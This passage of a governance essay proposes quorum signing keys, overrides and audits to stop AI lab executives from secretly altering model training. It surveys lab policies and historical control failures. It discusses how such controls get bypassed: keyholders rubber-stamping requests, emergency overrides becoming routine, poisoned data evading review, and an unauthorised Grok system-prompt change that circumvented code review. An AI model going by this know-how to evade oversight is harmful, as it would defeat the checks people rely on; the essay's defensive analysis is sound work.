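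In his reconstruction, Reversemode also explains why the canton's experts couldn't rescue the votes. He believes the sticks held the electoral board's passwords, from which the software calculates the decryption key. The passwords must be at least 24 characters long, which makes guessing hopeless, and the software wipes them from the computer after use. Because of these protections against theft, the canton couldn't recover the passwords either.

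If three sticks each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. But Basel's sticks belonged to one office, which presumably bought them together and looked after them in the same way, so a single mistake or intruder could ruin them all. A lab would run a similar risk if it gave five keyholders the same model of device and set them all up on the same afternoon.

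If Reversemode is right, a person can also destroy a key without being able to use it. A chief executive could have someone destroy three keyholders' devices, announce that the remaining keyholders could not form a quorum, and tell her administrators to put new public keys in the verifier. Replacing lost keys should therefore require at least as many people as an ordinary approval.

If the lab lost its signing keys, it wouldn't lose any models, because it could generate new keys. Losing decryption keys could leave a checkpoint unreadable, like Basel's ballots. A company won't take that risk with a model that cost $100 million to train, so it will keep a spare key, and anyone who can get the spare can decrypt the model without the keyholders. The lab could divide the spare among a separate group, as the operators of the internet's root key do.

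A monthly test would catch most losses early. Each keyholder would sign a harmless manifest on the device she uses for real approvals, and the lab would replace any key that failed while the others still worked. Lowering the number of required signatures until a missing key turns up is more tempting but more dangerous, because the exception may stay in place after it is needed. ICANN returned to normal key ceremonies after its staff stood in for absent officers during the pandemic, but Ronin's operators forgot to withdraw a temporary signing permission, and thieves used it.

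### Three approvals for $894 million

Even when no keys are lost, well-meaning keyholders can still approve something they don't understand. On 11 August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them about $894 million of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, explained in his February 2021 opinion how three people failed to catch the mistake.

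Citibank's software had no simple way to pay only the interest on Revlon's loan. Staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor in India filled in only the first. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three people believed that the first field was enough.

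The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with an option to continue. The warning didn't give the amount, and everyone expected some money to leave. Citibank noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeal court overturned his ruling in September 2022.

At Bybit, attackers had changed what the signers saw. Citibank's screen was genuine, but the second and third reviewers missed the error because they misunderstood the form in the same way as the first, so it looked right to them.

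Keyholders should see what a request will do, described plainly enough that a dangerous effect would alarm them. A prompt reading "Send $894 million outside the bank" would have stopped any of the three. For the weekend job, the keyholder's device could compare the request with the current policy and display "This job will train our best model and keep no record of the data." Ideally, one keyholder would use separate software to work out the effect from the manifest before seeing the requester's explanation.

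### Locks set to zero

People may also defeat a control because they think it endangers their main job. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted locks on the country's Minuteman nuclear missiles so that crews couldn't launch them without a code from higher command. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command installed the locks but set every digit of the code to zero. In his account, the commanders worried more about a code delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. The crews' checklist included a step to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled anything but zeros. Blair wrote that real codes came into use only in 1977.

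The Air Force denied this in a statement that became public in 2014, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair's evidence was largely his own memory of the job, and the public record doesn't settle the dispute. Even in his version, two officers still had to turn their keys together to launch, so the zeros would have removed only one of several barriers.

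If Blair was right, an inspector who asked whether the locks were installed would have been told, truthfully, that they were. A lab's quorum could weaken in the same way if all five keyholders chose the PIN 0000, or if busy directors left their devices with an assistant who signed every request. An auditor could ask each keyholder, without warning, to produce her device and explain the last request she signed.

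### Ninety minutes a day

The lab's keyholders might also start approving requests without reading them because there are too many. This can happen gradually, without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. Suppose they receive 20 exception requests a day but have only 90 minutes to review them, enough for 18 at five minutes each. After 60 working days, 120 requests are waiting, which is almost seven days' work. Managers complain, and the keyholders get through all 20 each day by spending four and a half minutes on each. If the number rises to 30 a day, they have only three minutes for each.

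The number of approval requests will probably grow faster than the number of reviewers, as the amount of code already has at Anthropic. AI agents can also write the justification for an exception, so a weak request may come with four pages of confident explanation. Entering a PIN to approve it is less work for the reviewer than rebutting the explanation.

A lab that alerts its keyholders to every harmless anomaly will train them to dismiss alerts. Doctors have had the same problem with prescribing software. In a 2006 review of research on that software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alerts warned about trivial risks, but a doctor who repeatedly dismisses useless alerts is poorly prepared for one that matters.

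The outside auditor could measure how carefully keyholders read requests by submitting a few false ones that any careful reader would refuse, such as one that names the wrong starting checkpoint. Airports similarly test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If the keyholders approve three of ten false requests, the board knows roughly how often they miss a bad one. The verifier would have to recognise the false requests and refuse to run them, and the lab's managers shouldn't know which ones they are.

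### An override for a broken logging service

Approval will sometimes take too long even when keyholders respond promptly. Suppose the logging service crashes at 3 a.m. on a Saturday during the lab's largest training run, and the scheduler halts the run as designed. Engineers have a fix within hours, but it changes required software, so it needs three signatures and then a 72-hour wait. If the run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the delay costs $480,000 a day.

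If there is no official way to bypass the wait for approvals, someone will find an unofficial one. Google's override, which a single developer can use, is too permissive for a lab. One keyholder can already stop a run, so the lab needs an emergency override only for resuming work.

If the approval process gets in the way, the lab should waive the waiting period but still require three signatures. It would need a rota so that enough keyholders could be reached at weekends. The chief executive could ask for an override, but her signature shouldn't count towards the three.

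A time limit alone wouldn't be enough, because a small fine-tuning job can finish in a day. The override should only let the lab replace a control with a fallback that the keyholders approved in advance. If the logging service is down, for example, the job could write its logs to a sealed disk that the auditor collects on Monday. Data review has no such fallback, so a job whose data hasn't been reviewed would have to wait. The chief executive's weekend order would fail on both logging and data review.

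On Saturday the override would work like this:

1. An engineer submits the manifest, the fallback and the reason. She also files the ordinary request for the repair, which starts the 72-hour wait as soon as three keyholders have signed it.
2. Three keyholders sign an override for that one manifest, valid for 24 hours.
3. The verifier notifies all five keyholders and the auditor, and starts the job only after the auditor's server has acknowledged the message.
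4. The keyholders can renew the override twice, with fresh signatures each time. By then the ordinary request has taken effect or somebody has stopped it.
5. Every checkpoint saved in the meantime goes into quarantine. The same run can continue from it, but no other job can open it and no server can offer it to users.

Somebody who didn't sign must then review the case within seven days. With five keyholders and three signatures, only one person is left besides the chief executive, so the lab should also have an outside reviewer under contract. The reviewer would compare what ran with the manifest, read the logs on the sealed disk, check that the temporary permission has been removed, and decide whether the ordinary route could have handled the case. The reviewer should have to record the hashes she compared and what she found in the logs, because a box marked "reviewed" would be too easy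 to tick without doing the checks.

If the review isn't finished within seven days, the consequences must be automatic, because the person who would impose them may be the one who wants no review. The key service would stop releasing the quarantined checkpoints, and the main run would halt at its next restart. The verifier would also reject new overrides until the review is finished. This penalises a lab even when its reviewer is ill, but it gives the chief executive a strong reason to find a replacement. It also gives her a reason to press for a quick, favourable report, so the auditor should choose the reviewer.

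### When exceptions become the schedule

A leader can escape the controls without abolishing them or lying about an emergency, by leaving two posts on the data-review team unfilled and setting launch dates as if reviews still took two days. Soon every product team has a real deadline and a real delay, so their requests for exceptions are honest. When a competitor launches a model, the keyholders get ten requests in a week and approve them all, because refusing one team after helping nine would look unfair. By summer, teams plan on getting an exception. The leader may have intended none of this and only wanted to save money.

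NASA went through something similar before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that booster managers had formally barred launches the previous summer because hot gas was damaging the seals in the rockets' joints. They then waived the bar for six flights in a row, and each successful flight made the next waiver easier to justify. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know about the bar or the waivers.

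A lab's outside directors would have a better chance of noticing if the auditor sent them a few figures every month, calculated from the verifier's own log. The numbers here are invented:

| Figure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency overrides | 3 | 14 |
| Overrides reviewed within seven days | 3 of 3 | 7 of 14 |
| Typical wait for an ordinary decision | 4 days | 11 days |
| Ordinary exceptions refused | 6 of 100 | 0 of 140 |
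| Jobs on protected checkpoints that ran with every standard control | 99% | 88% |

The rise in overrides, together with the longer wait, suggests that people are using the emergency route because the ordinary one has stopped working, though the rise alone could be due to server problems that month. With more requests and late reviews, the fall in refusals to zero more likely means that the keyholders have stopped reading the requests than that the requests have improved.

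A lab that averages three unrelated emergencies a month will have six or more by chance in about one month in twelve, so a single month that high proves little. Fourteen in a month would almost never happen by chance.

Managers can also improve the figures without improving anything else. Suppose that seven of June's 14 overrides were reviewed on time, three were reviewed late and four were never reviewed. A manager who counts only completed reviews can report 70% on time, when the true figure is 50%. The auditor should count jobs and computing time as well as approvals, because one override could cover 40 jobs. The last row of the table matters most because the number of overrides would drop to zero if the keyholders changed the policy to exempt the product teams. That row should measure jobs against the controls in force when the scheme began, even if the policy has since dropped some of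 them.

The directors should also agree in advance on what they will do if overrides become frequent. One rule might be that after two months with more than ten overrides, the lab must either hire reviewers or ask the quorum to change the policy openly, with the usual wait and public notice. Until the lab did either, the verifier would limit it to three overrides a month. The chief executive could still argue that the controls were too slow for a competitive market, and she might be right, but she would have to make that argument to the keyholders once, as a proposed change of policy.

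## Who should hold the keys, and how many must sign?

The lab gave its five keys to the chief executive, the head of safety, two independent directors and an outside auditor. The chief executive is an odd choice, because the quorum exists mainly to restrain her. With a key, she has to persuade only two people to weaken a control, instead of three. Her key could go to a second outsider, and she would lose little because she could still propose any job or policy.

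### The candidates

No lab seems to have tried any of these people as keyholders, so the entries in this table are judgements based on their ordinary jobs.

| | Knowledge of the training | Speed | Independence from the chief executive | Who can remove them | What they risk by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Second-hand | Days | Fair, if she didn't pick them | Whoever elects the board | The seat, perhaps a friendship |
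| Head of safety | Detailed | Minutes | Weak | The chief executive | Job and unvested shares |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Good on models, patchy on this lab | Hours to days | Fair, if she doesn't control the contract | Whoever signs the contract | The next contract |
| Trustee | Second-hand | Days | Good | Depends on the trust agreement | Little, if paid in advance |
| Escrow agent | None | Hours | Good | The parties to the agreement | A client |
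| Public body | Uneven | Weeks | Good | The government | Political trouble |

The people who know most about a training run are the easiest for the chief executive to fire. The head of safety could tell within minutes that a manifest removes the logging line for no good reason, but she reports to the chief executive who wants it removed.

Directors are safer from dismissal but depend on what management tells them. In winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. If a director relies on the chief executive to explain a manifest, the director's signature adds little protection. Anthropic's board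 has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Directors with such backgrounds would probably need a technical adviser whom the chief executive doesn't employ.

An outside evaluator, a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities, understands training better than most directors but sees only what the lab shows it. It also wants to be hired again, and if it refuses to sign an exception, the chief executive may replace it with a more agreeable firm. A firm that signs exceptions and later audits them is checking its own work. If two outsiders hold keys, the lab can ask the one who didn't sign to do the audit.

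A trustee holds property or powers for a stated purpose and has to use judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known example at an AI lab, though it elects directors and holds no signing keys. Anthropic (2026) said that its trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. A lab would want roughly the same independence in an outside keyholder.

An escrow agent's only job is to hold something and release it once the parties have met written conditions. The agent is therefore a poor judge of exceptions. The role does suit holding the spare decryption keys, because the lab wants their custodian to follow the conditions and have no opinions about the model.

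The chief executive can't dismiss a public body, such as a regulator, but that body would struggle to handle 20 exceptions a day. The terms a company agrees with a public body can also change. OpenAI reached an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, and Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask them to modify it if the company's structure hurts its planned share sale. A public body might fit best as an extra signatory for the quarterly policy and for changes to the list of keyholders, both of which can wait a few weeks.

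### Counting refusals and signatures

With n keyholders and a quorum of m, n − m + 1 refusals are enough to block a request, so under a five-of-five rule one person can block any request.

A higher quorum also makes it more likely that too few keyholders can be reached in time. Suppose the lab has a 90% chance of reaching each of five keyholders in time, independently of the others. It could then assemble a three-of-five quorum 99.1% of the time, a four-of-five quorum 91.9% of the time and a five-of-five quorum 59.0% of the time.

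The same formula gives the risk of an improper approval. If each keyholder has a 0.1 probability of giving in to pressure, three or more give in 0.9% of the time. Both figures improve with seven keyholders and a quorum of four. The lab can then get its signatures 99.7% of the time, and an improper approval goes through 0.3% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the results again depend on the keyholders being independent.

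Suppose three of the five keyholders report to the same executive and give in together, still with a probability of 0.1. They are enough for a quorum, so the risk is 10%, nearly 12 times what it would be if all five decided independently. The other two keyholders don't affect this risk, because two people can neither approve a request nor block one.

### One signature from each group

The lab can prevent this by sorting the keyholders into groups and requiring a signature from each group. If the five are three employees, one director and one auditor, a bad approval now happens only if the employees, the director and the auditor all give in, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But every approval also needs the director and the auditor, and the lab reaches both only 81% of the time.

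Having two people in each outside group would solve most of that. Suppose the keyholders are the head of safety, two directors and two outsiders, and three must sign, including at least one director and one outsider. The head of safety can supply the third signature but can't block anything alone. In the worst case, she and both directors give in together, perhaps because the chief executive chose all three.

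| Five keyholders | Three signatures needed | Quorum available | Risk if three give in together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees, one director, one auditor | From anyone | 99.1% | 10% |
| Three employees, one director, one auditor | One from each group | 81% | 0.1% |
| Head of safety, two directors, two outsiders | From anyone | 99.1% | 10% |
| Head of safety, two directors, two outsiders | Including a director and an outsider | 97.7% | 1.9% |

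The rule in the last row looks like the best compromise. It cuts the risk by four-fifths, but about one time in 70 the lab fails to reach a quorum that it would have reached under an ordinary three-of-five rule. It also makes blocking easier, because two outsiders can now stop a request that the other three signers support.

With a multisignature, a rule about which groups must sign takes only a few more lines of code. The verifier labels each public key with its group, counts three valid signatures and checks that their labels satisfy the rule. A threshold signature doesn't show who took part, so the lab would need a separate key for each group.

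The labels for key holders have to describe who depends on whom. In the calculation of how many must sign, an auditor whose fees the finance department can withhold belongs with the employees, whatever his contractual title, and so does a director who is on the board because the chief executive asked for him.

### What a board can promise

The directors could set up the quorum with an ordinary resolution, but they or their successors could repeal it at the next meeting. Stockholders usually choose the directors, so a stockholder who controls most of the votes can usually replace the board with one willing to repeal the quorum.

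Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, splits the power to choose its directors. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. An entity owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes for the other directors and on general stockholder matters. The founders mostly decide by majority how to vote it, so the chief executive doesn't control that share alone, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* points out. If Anthropic gave signing keys to two directors, the founders would find it harder to replace directors elected by the trust than the others.

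A lab might instead try to bind future boards by contract. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his consent for many kinds of decision. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that most of the agreement's control provisions were invalid. Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company. According to Akin's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists*, Laster held that a company can restrict the board's judgement in this way only through its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) adds that most or all of the same provisions would have been valid in the charter. According to Mondaq's *Moelis and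 its aftermath*, Laster also mentioned a "golden share", which gives its holder specific control rights but no economic rights.

The Delaware legislature responded within five months. Its amendment, Section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, lets a company make agreements like Moelis's with current or prospective stockholders without putting them in the charter. The governor signed it on 17 July 2024. The law firm Stradley Ronon reported that critics complained that the drafters had rushed and that the amendment would make it easier for boards to hand over their authority.

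On 20 January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). Because a charter amendment could have achieved the same thing, the court held that the provisions were voidable, meaning that they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. It did not decide whether they were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

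A lab that wants a quorum its directors can't easily repeal should be wary of relying on the 2024 amendment, which covers contracts with stockholders. An auditor or public body usually owns no shares. The lab could sell each of them one share, or give them an ordinary commercial contract and hope that a court treats a veto over logging like a bank's conditions on a loan. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on an AI lab. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, notes that under the amendment a stockholder may have a remedy for breach but can't carry out corporate action alone. The verifier would block the weekend job before it ran, whereas a court might award damages months after the lab had trained the model.

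The charter is the stronger place for the rule, because the board must propose any amendment and the stockholders must approve it. A controlling stockholder can arrange both by replacing the board first, so the keyholders would also need a golden share whose rights nobody can remove without their consent. Anthropic has done something similar for its trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's charter from before the listing, under which converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a large majority of several classes of shares.

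### Five days at OpenAI

A board with full legal authority can still be forced to reverse its decision. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman. The management team learned of it from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and by that evening the company's president, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no vote on the board, soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The NZ Herald reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, expressed regret and joined the call. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of those four directors left the board.

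The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, according to OpenAI's summary. The directors had failed to persuade the people who had to keep working under their decision.

Keyholders would have some advantages over that board. A keyholder who refuses only has to leave things as they are, while the board had to change something and then keep the company running. Staff are also less likely to rebel over a logging rule than over the firing of a popular chief executive, at least until refusals delay launches that affect the value of their shares.

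Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff exposes a bigger weakness. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could have continued their work there. If an investor or cloud partner has its own readable copy of a lab's best checkpoint, the chief executive can move the work to that partner and bypass the keyholders. The partner's copy needs the same key-release gate, controlled by the same keyholders.

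The directors also said very little in public about why they had acted. Keyholders who refuse an important request should therefore give their reasons to the staff the same day, without revealing the customer's secrets. Otherwise the chief executive will be the only person who explains the refusal.

### Replacing a keyholder

After the reversal at OpenAI, pressure on the directors led to changes in the board. A chief executive who can replace keyholders doesn't need to persuade them, so the lab's rules have to keep her from starting a replacement on her own.

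Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, suggest some conditions for outside overseers of AI companies. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed posts on its social networks, so they have an interest in its reputation. They want irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and an overseeing body that controls its own membership. They also criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. A lab could adapt these ideas:

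1. Each keyholder serves five years, and one term ends each year. Nobody can cut a term short except for a reason on a written list, such as a shared device, a serious conflict of interest or 30 days without an answer. Refusing to sign is never a reason.
2. Two keyholders from different groups can ask for a removal, and an arbitrator named in advance decides. The chief executive can send evidence but can't open a case.
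3. Each group fills its own vacancies. The safety staff elect their keyholder by secret ballot, directors whom the chief executive didn't nominate choose the director keyholders, and an outside professional body draws up the shortlist for the outsiders.
4. Every keyholder has a deputy, enrolled in advance, and the quorum stays at three however many places are vacant.
5. The lab pays the outsiders' fees for the whole term into an account it can't draw on, and insures all five against legal costs.

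The third rule is needed because staggered terms and the 90-day delay for new keyholders would only delay a patient chief executive. If she could choose every successor and the safety keyholder already signed whatever she asked, she would need to appoint only one friendly director and one friendly outsider. If those two seats opened a year apart, she would have her quorum 15 months after the first vacancy.

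The fourth rule deals with vacancies, which can shift power without a vote. When loops described Anthropic's seven-seat board in October 2026, before the listing, one of the four seats that the trust fills had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive could generally break a tie. A lab's signing quorum would have the same problem if a missing director meant that two signatures were enough.

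If the chief executive dismisses the head of safety, the elected deputy's signature starts to count after the usual 90 days. Dismissing the deputy too would only prolong the vacancy, which gives the chief executive no extra signature.

If a key is stolen or broken, any other keyholder should be able to suspend it immediately, without waiting for an arbitrator. The suspension should last seven days unless the arbitrator extends it. Suspending a key can never make approval easier, because the quorum stays at three.

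### Who restrains the keyholders?

The main objection to splitting the keys is that it takes power from a chief executive, who answers to a board and to the law, and gives it to people who may answer to nobody. They could delay urgent safety work through caution or ignorance. They might also demand money or favors in return for not using their veto.

The first danger is that outside signers could block work that would make a model safer. Suppose customers find that the lab's newest model helps people break into hospital computers. The fix is to fine-tune it on examples of such attacks, but the data-review service rejects the examples as dangerous, so the job becomes an exception that needs signatures. The two outsiders don't understand why anyone would train a model on attacks, and their refusal to sign stops three better-informed people from making the fix.

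If keyholders refuse to sign, the lab can still withdraw a dangerous model or return to an earlier one they approved. Neither step needs a signature, so the dangerous model doesn't have to stay in service during the dispute. This may cost the lab money and annoy customers who did nothing wrong, which is acceptable if it happens once a year. A keyholder who refuses should also have to give a written reason within a day, and if a keyholder doesn't respond, the request should pass to the deputy. Neither rule helps if the outside keyholders are stubborn and wrong. The best protection against that is to choose at least one who has trained models.

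The second danger depends on how much the keyholders control. Moelis's founder had consent rights over almost everything his board did, which made him something close to a second board. A keyholder who can only refuse logging exemptions has little to sell. But the lab's policy also requires three signatures before it releases a model to customers, and a release may be worth billions of dollars. An outside keyholder could hint that he would approve a release sooner if the lab also hired his firm for consulting. For releases, the keyholders should therefore check only a written list: whether the required tests ran, whether the checkpoint's ancestry is complete, and whether any control was missing. Anyone who refuses must name the item that failed, which makes it easier to expose a refusal with an ulterior motive.

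Stockholders could also hold a last-resort override, as they do over Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's lawyers, describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust, with a threshold that rises over time. The critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questions whether a trust that others can amend has much real power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An override controlled by those groups would be a poor safeguard at a lab whose chief executive is a founder and whose staff, as shareholders, stand to gain from its next launch.

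A better override would count only the votes of stockholders outside management, require perhaps three-quarters of them, and take effect 180 days after a public notice. Stockholders could use it to replace all five keyholders at once, but not to approve a training job. Investors may want fast launches as much as the chief executive does, so they could still install a more compliant group. But they would have to announce this publicly six months ahead, and the old keyholders could use that time to tell customers and regulators why they had refused.

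## What do AI labs do now?

No AI lab seems to have given signing keys to its directors or an outside auditor. Labs have published simpler rules. Some stop any employee from opening a model's weights alone, and one lets a board committee hold back a release. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers study some of its training from the inside.

Public documents are an imperfect guide to what labs do, because security teams have good reasons to keep some controls secret and companies can announce rules they don't follow.

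### Anthropic's second person

In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It compared the rule to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needed access would give a business reason, and a coworker would grant it for a limited time. Anthropic said it was already introducing these controls and that smaller labs could do the same.

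The rule would stop a spy who stole one engineer's password. It would do much less about the weekend job, because the coworker approves access to a system, not what the engineer runs there. The customer's deadline is a business reason, and the engineer and the coworker both work for the chief executive who gave the order. Anthropic didn't discuss executives in the post. It also recommended records linking a deployed model to the company that developed it, but those wouldn't identify who in the company approved the model.

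In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights, tighter procedures for changing its systems, and a list of the programs that staff computers may run. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said whether the two-person rule applies to its leaders.

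Anthropic's current plans come closer to addressing the problem of a leader who tampers with training. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders haven't manipulated the training. This monitoring could reveal tampering but wouldn't prevent it, and it would restrain a chief executive only if the alerts also went to someone she couldn't dismiss. Anthropic redacts the public roadmap and shares the full version with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a stricter rule may exist that outsiders can't see.

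Anthropic has also started using signatures, though machines make them. In October 2026, it reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write. A prototype on its live systems checks that the output comes from a particular set of weights. The signing has caught one rare and harmless glitch so far. Anthropic began the project because attackers might alter its models after training, and the check could expose a swapped model. The check can't show whether the right people approved the weights it uses as a reference.

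Some decisions rest with one person. Under a goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is finished. Staff then have to complete the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026, so it is unclear whether the officer still has this power. A secretly altered model would be most likely to stay in internal use, so a lab with split keys would want to require three signatures for this exception.

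According to the same update, Anthropic has stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the published principles that its model Claude is meant to follow. It stopped because the check had found nothing that its other reviews missed, and a later re-run found nothing either. This explanation is reasonable, and keyholders would probably have accepted it. But the check would also have found nothing if poisoned data could evade it. Anthropic chose to announce the change, but another company could drop a similar check without telling anyone.

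Anthropic's management shares one decision with outsiders. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an external review of the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. That makes it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer, but the review doesn't hold up a training run.

### The other large labs

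OpenAI wrote in a June 2024 post on the security of its research systems that access to storage holding model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a similar rule for launching a training run or changing the training data.

OpenAI has a board committee that can overrule management on releases. In a February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) stated that this Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has campaigned over OpenAI's change of structure, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The group adds that the public doesn't know when or why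 the committee acted.

This is the best evidence that someone at a lab other than its managers can stop something. But it covers only releases, and the weekend model may never be released. The committee also depends on staff to obey it, because no published account describes servers that block a model from running without the committee's approval.

The law already requires labs to write down some of their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and is meant to satisfy rules in California and Europe. Such a document would be a sensible place to state who may lift a training control.

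Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a planned security level called "lockdown of unilateral access". At that level, nobody outside the core research team could open raw model weights alone, unless a business need justified an exception. The core team's exemption matters here because its members train the models. The framework's 2025 versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. Google also requires a second engineer to review code. This rule covers far more systems, but Google exempts some machine-learning work from it.

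Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, limits access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Any one of those experts might be able to act alone, so the limit doesn't amount to a quorum. Meta doesn't seem to have published a rule that requires a second person's approval.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, without authorisation and circumvented the code review for such changes. The company didn't name the person, but it promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. So xAI had an approval process, but its systems didn't block unapproved changes.

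The table covers rules about who must approve what. A dash means that the company doesn't seem to have published one.

| | Access to weights | Changes to code or systems | Training launches | Deployment | Are executives bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people (2025) | Two-party control proposed (2023); tighter procedures (2025) | Two-party access to training systems proposed (2023) | One officer could allow temporary internal use (2026) | Not stated |
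| OpenAI | Several approvers (2024) | — | — | A board committee can delay releases (2025) | On releases |
| Google | No lone access outside the core team, at a planned level (2024) | A second engineer, with exceptions (2024) | — | Automatic checks on most software (2024) | Not stated |
| Meta | A small group, for the most dangerous models (2025) | — | — | — | Not stated |
| xAI | — | Review of prompt changes (2025) | — | — | Not stated |

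The emptiest column is the one for training launches, where a signed manifest would do most of its work.

### What outside experts recommend

Labs and policy writers often measure security against RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. It sets out five levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab should be able to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for an easy target
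3. organised cybercrime groups and insiders
4. the ordinary operations of leading state hackers
5. those states' highest-priority operations

Reaching the fifth level would be extremely hard for any company. But all five levels concern theft, and the chief executive in the weekend case doesn't need to steal anything. A lab could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service and still let its chief executive fine-tune them without logs. Banerjee and Aarne call integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes, the neglected half of the problem, and write that no comparable framework defines security levels for it.

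Their own recommendation that several people approve dataset changes, filter updates and deployments comes closest to a split-key scheme. Filter updates need approval because an attacker who couldn't touch the data might replace a good filter with a worse one, or make it less accurate during its development. To catch this, they suggest planting samples that a working filter should reject. They would also split the filtering work between teams so that no insider understands all of it, though they admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

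The list of actions that need several approvals doesn't include launching a run or switching off its logs. Banerjee and Aarne also don't say who the approvers should be, so the executives they warn about could satisfy the rule by telling three engineers on the same team to sign.

They expect slow progress, because many of these measures reduce productivity and the market gives companies little reason to pay for them. They recommend that NIST write voluntary security guidance and that the US government run exercises in which specialists attack labs' systems and try to poison their models. Such an exercise could include someone playing the chief executive, with authority to give orders to staff.

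### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An article in the National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
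3. An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company deals with them.

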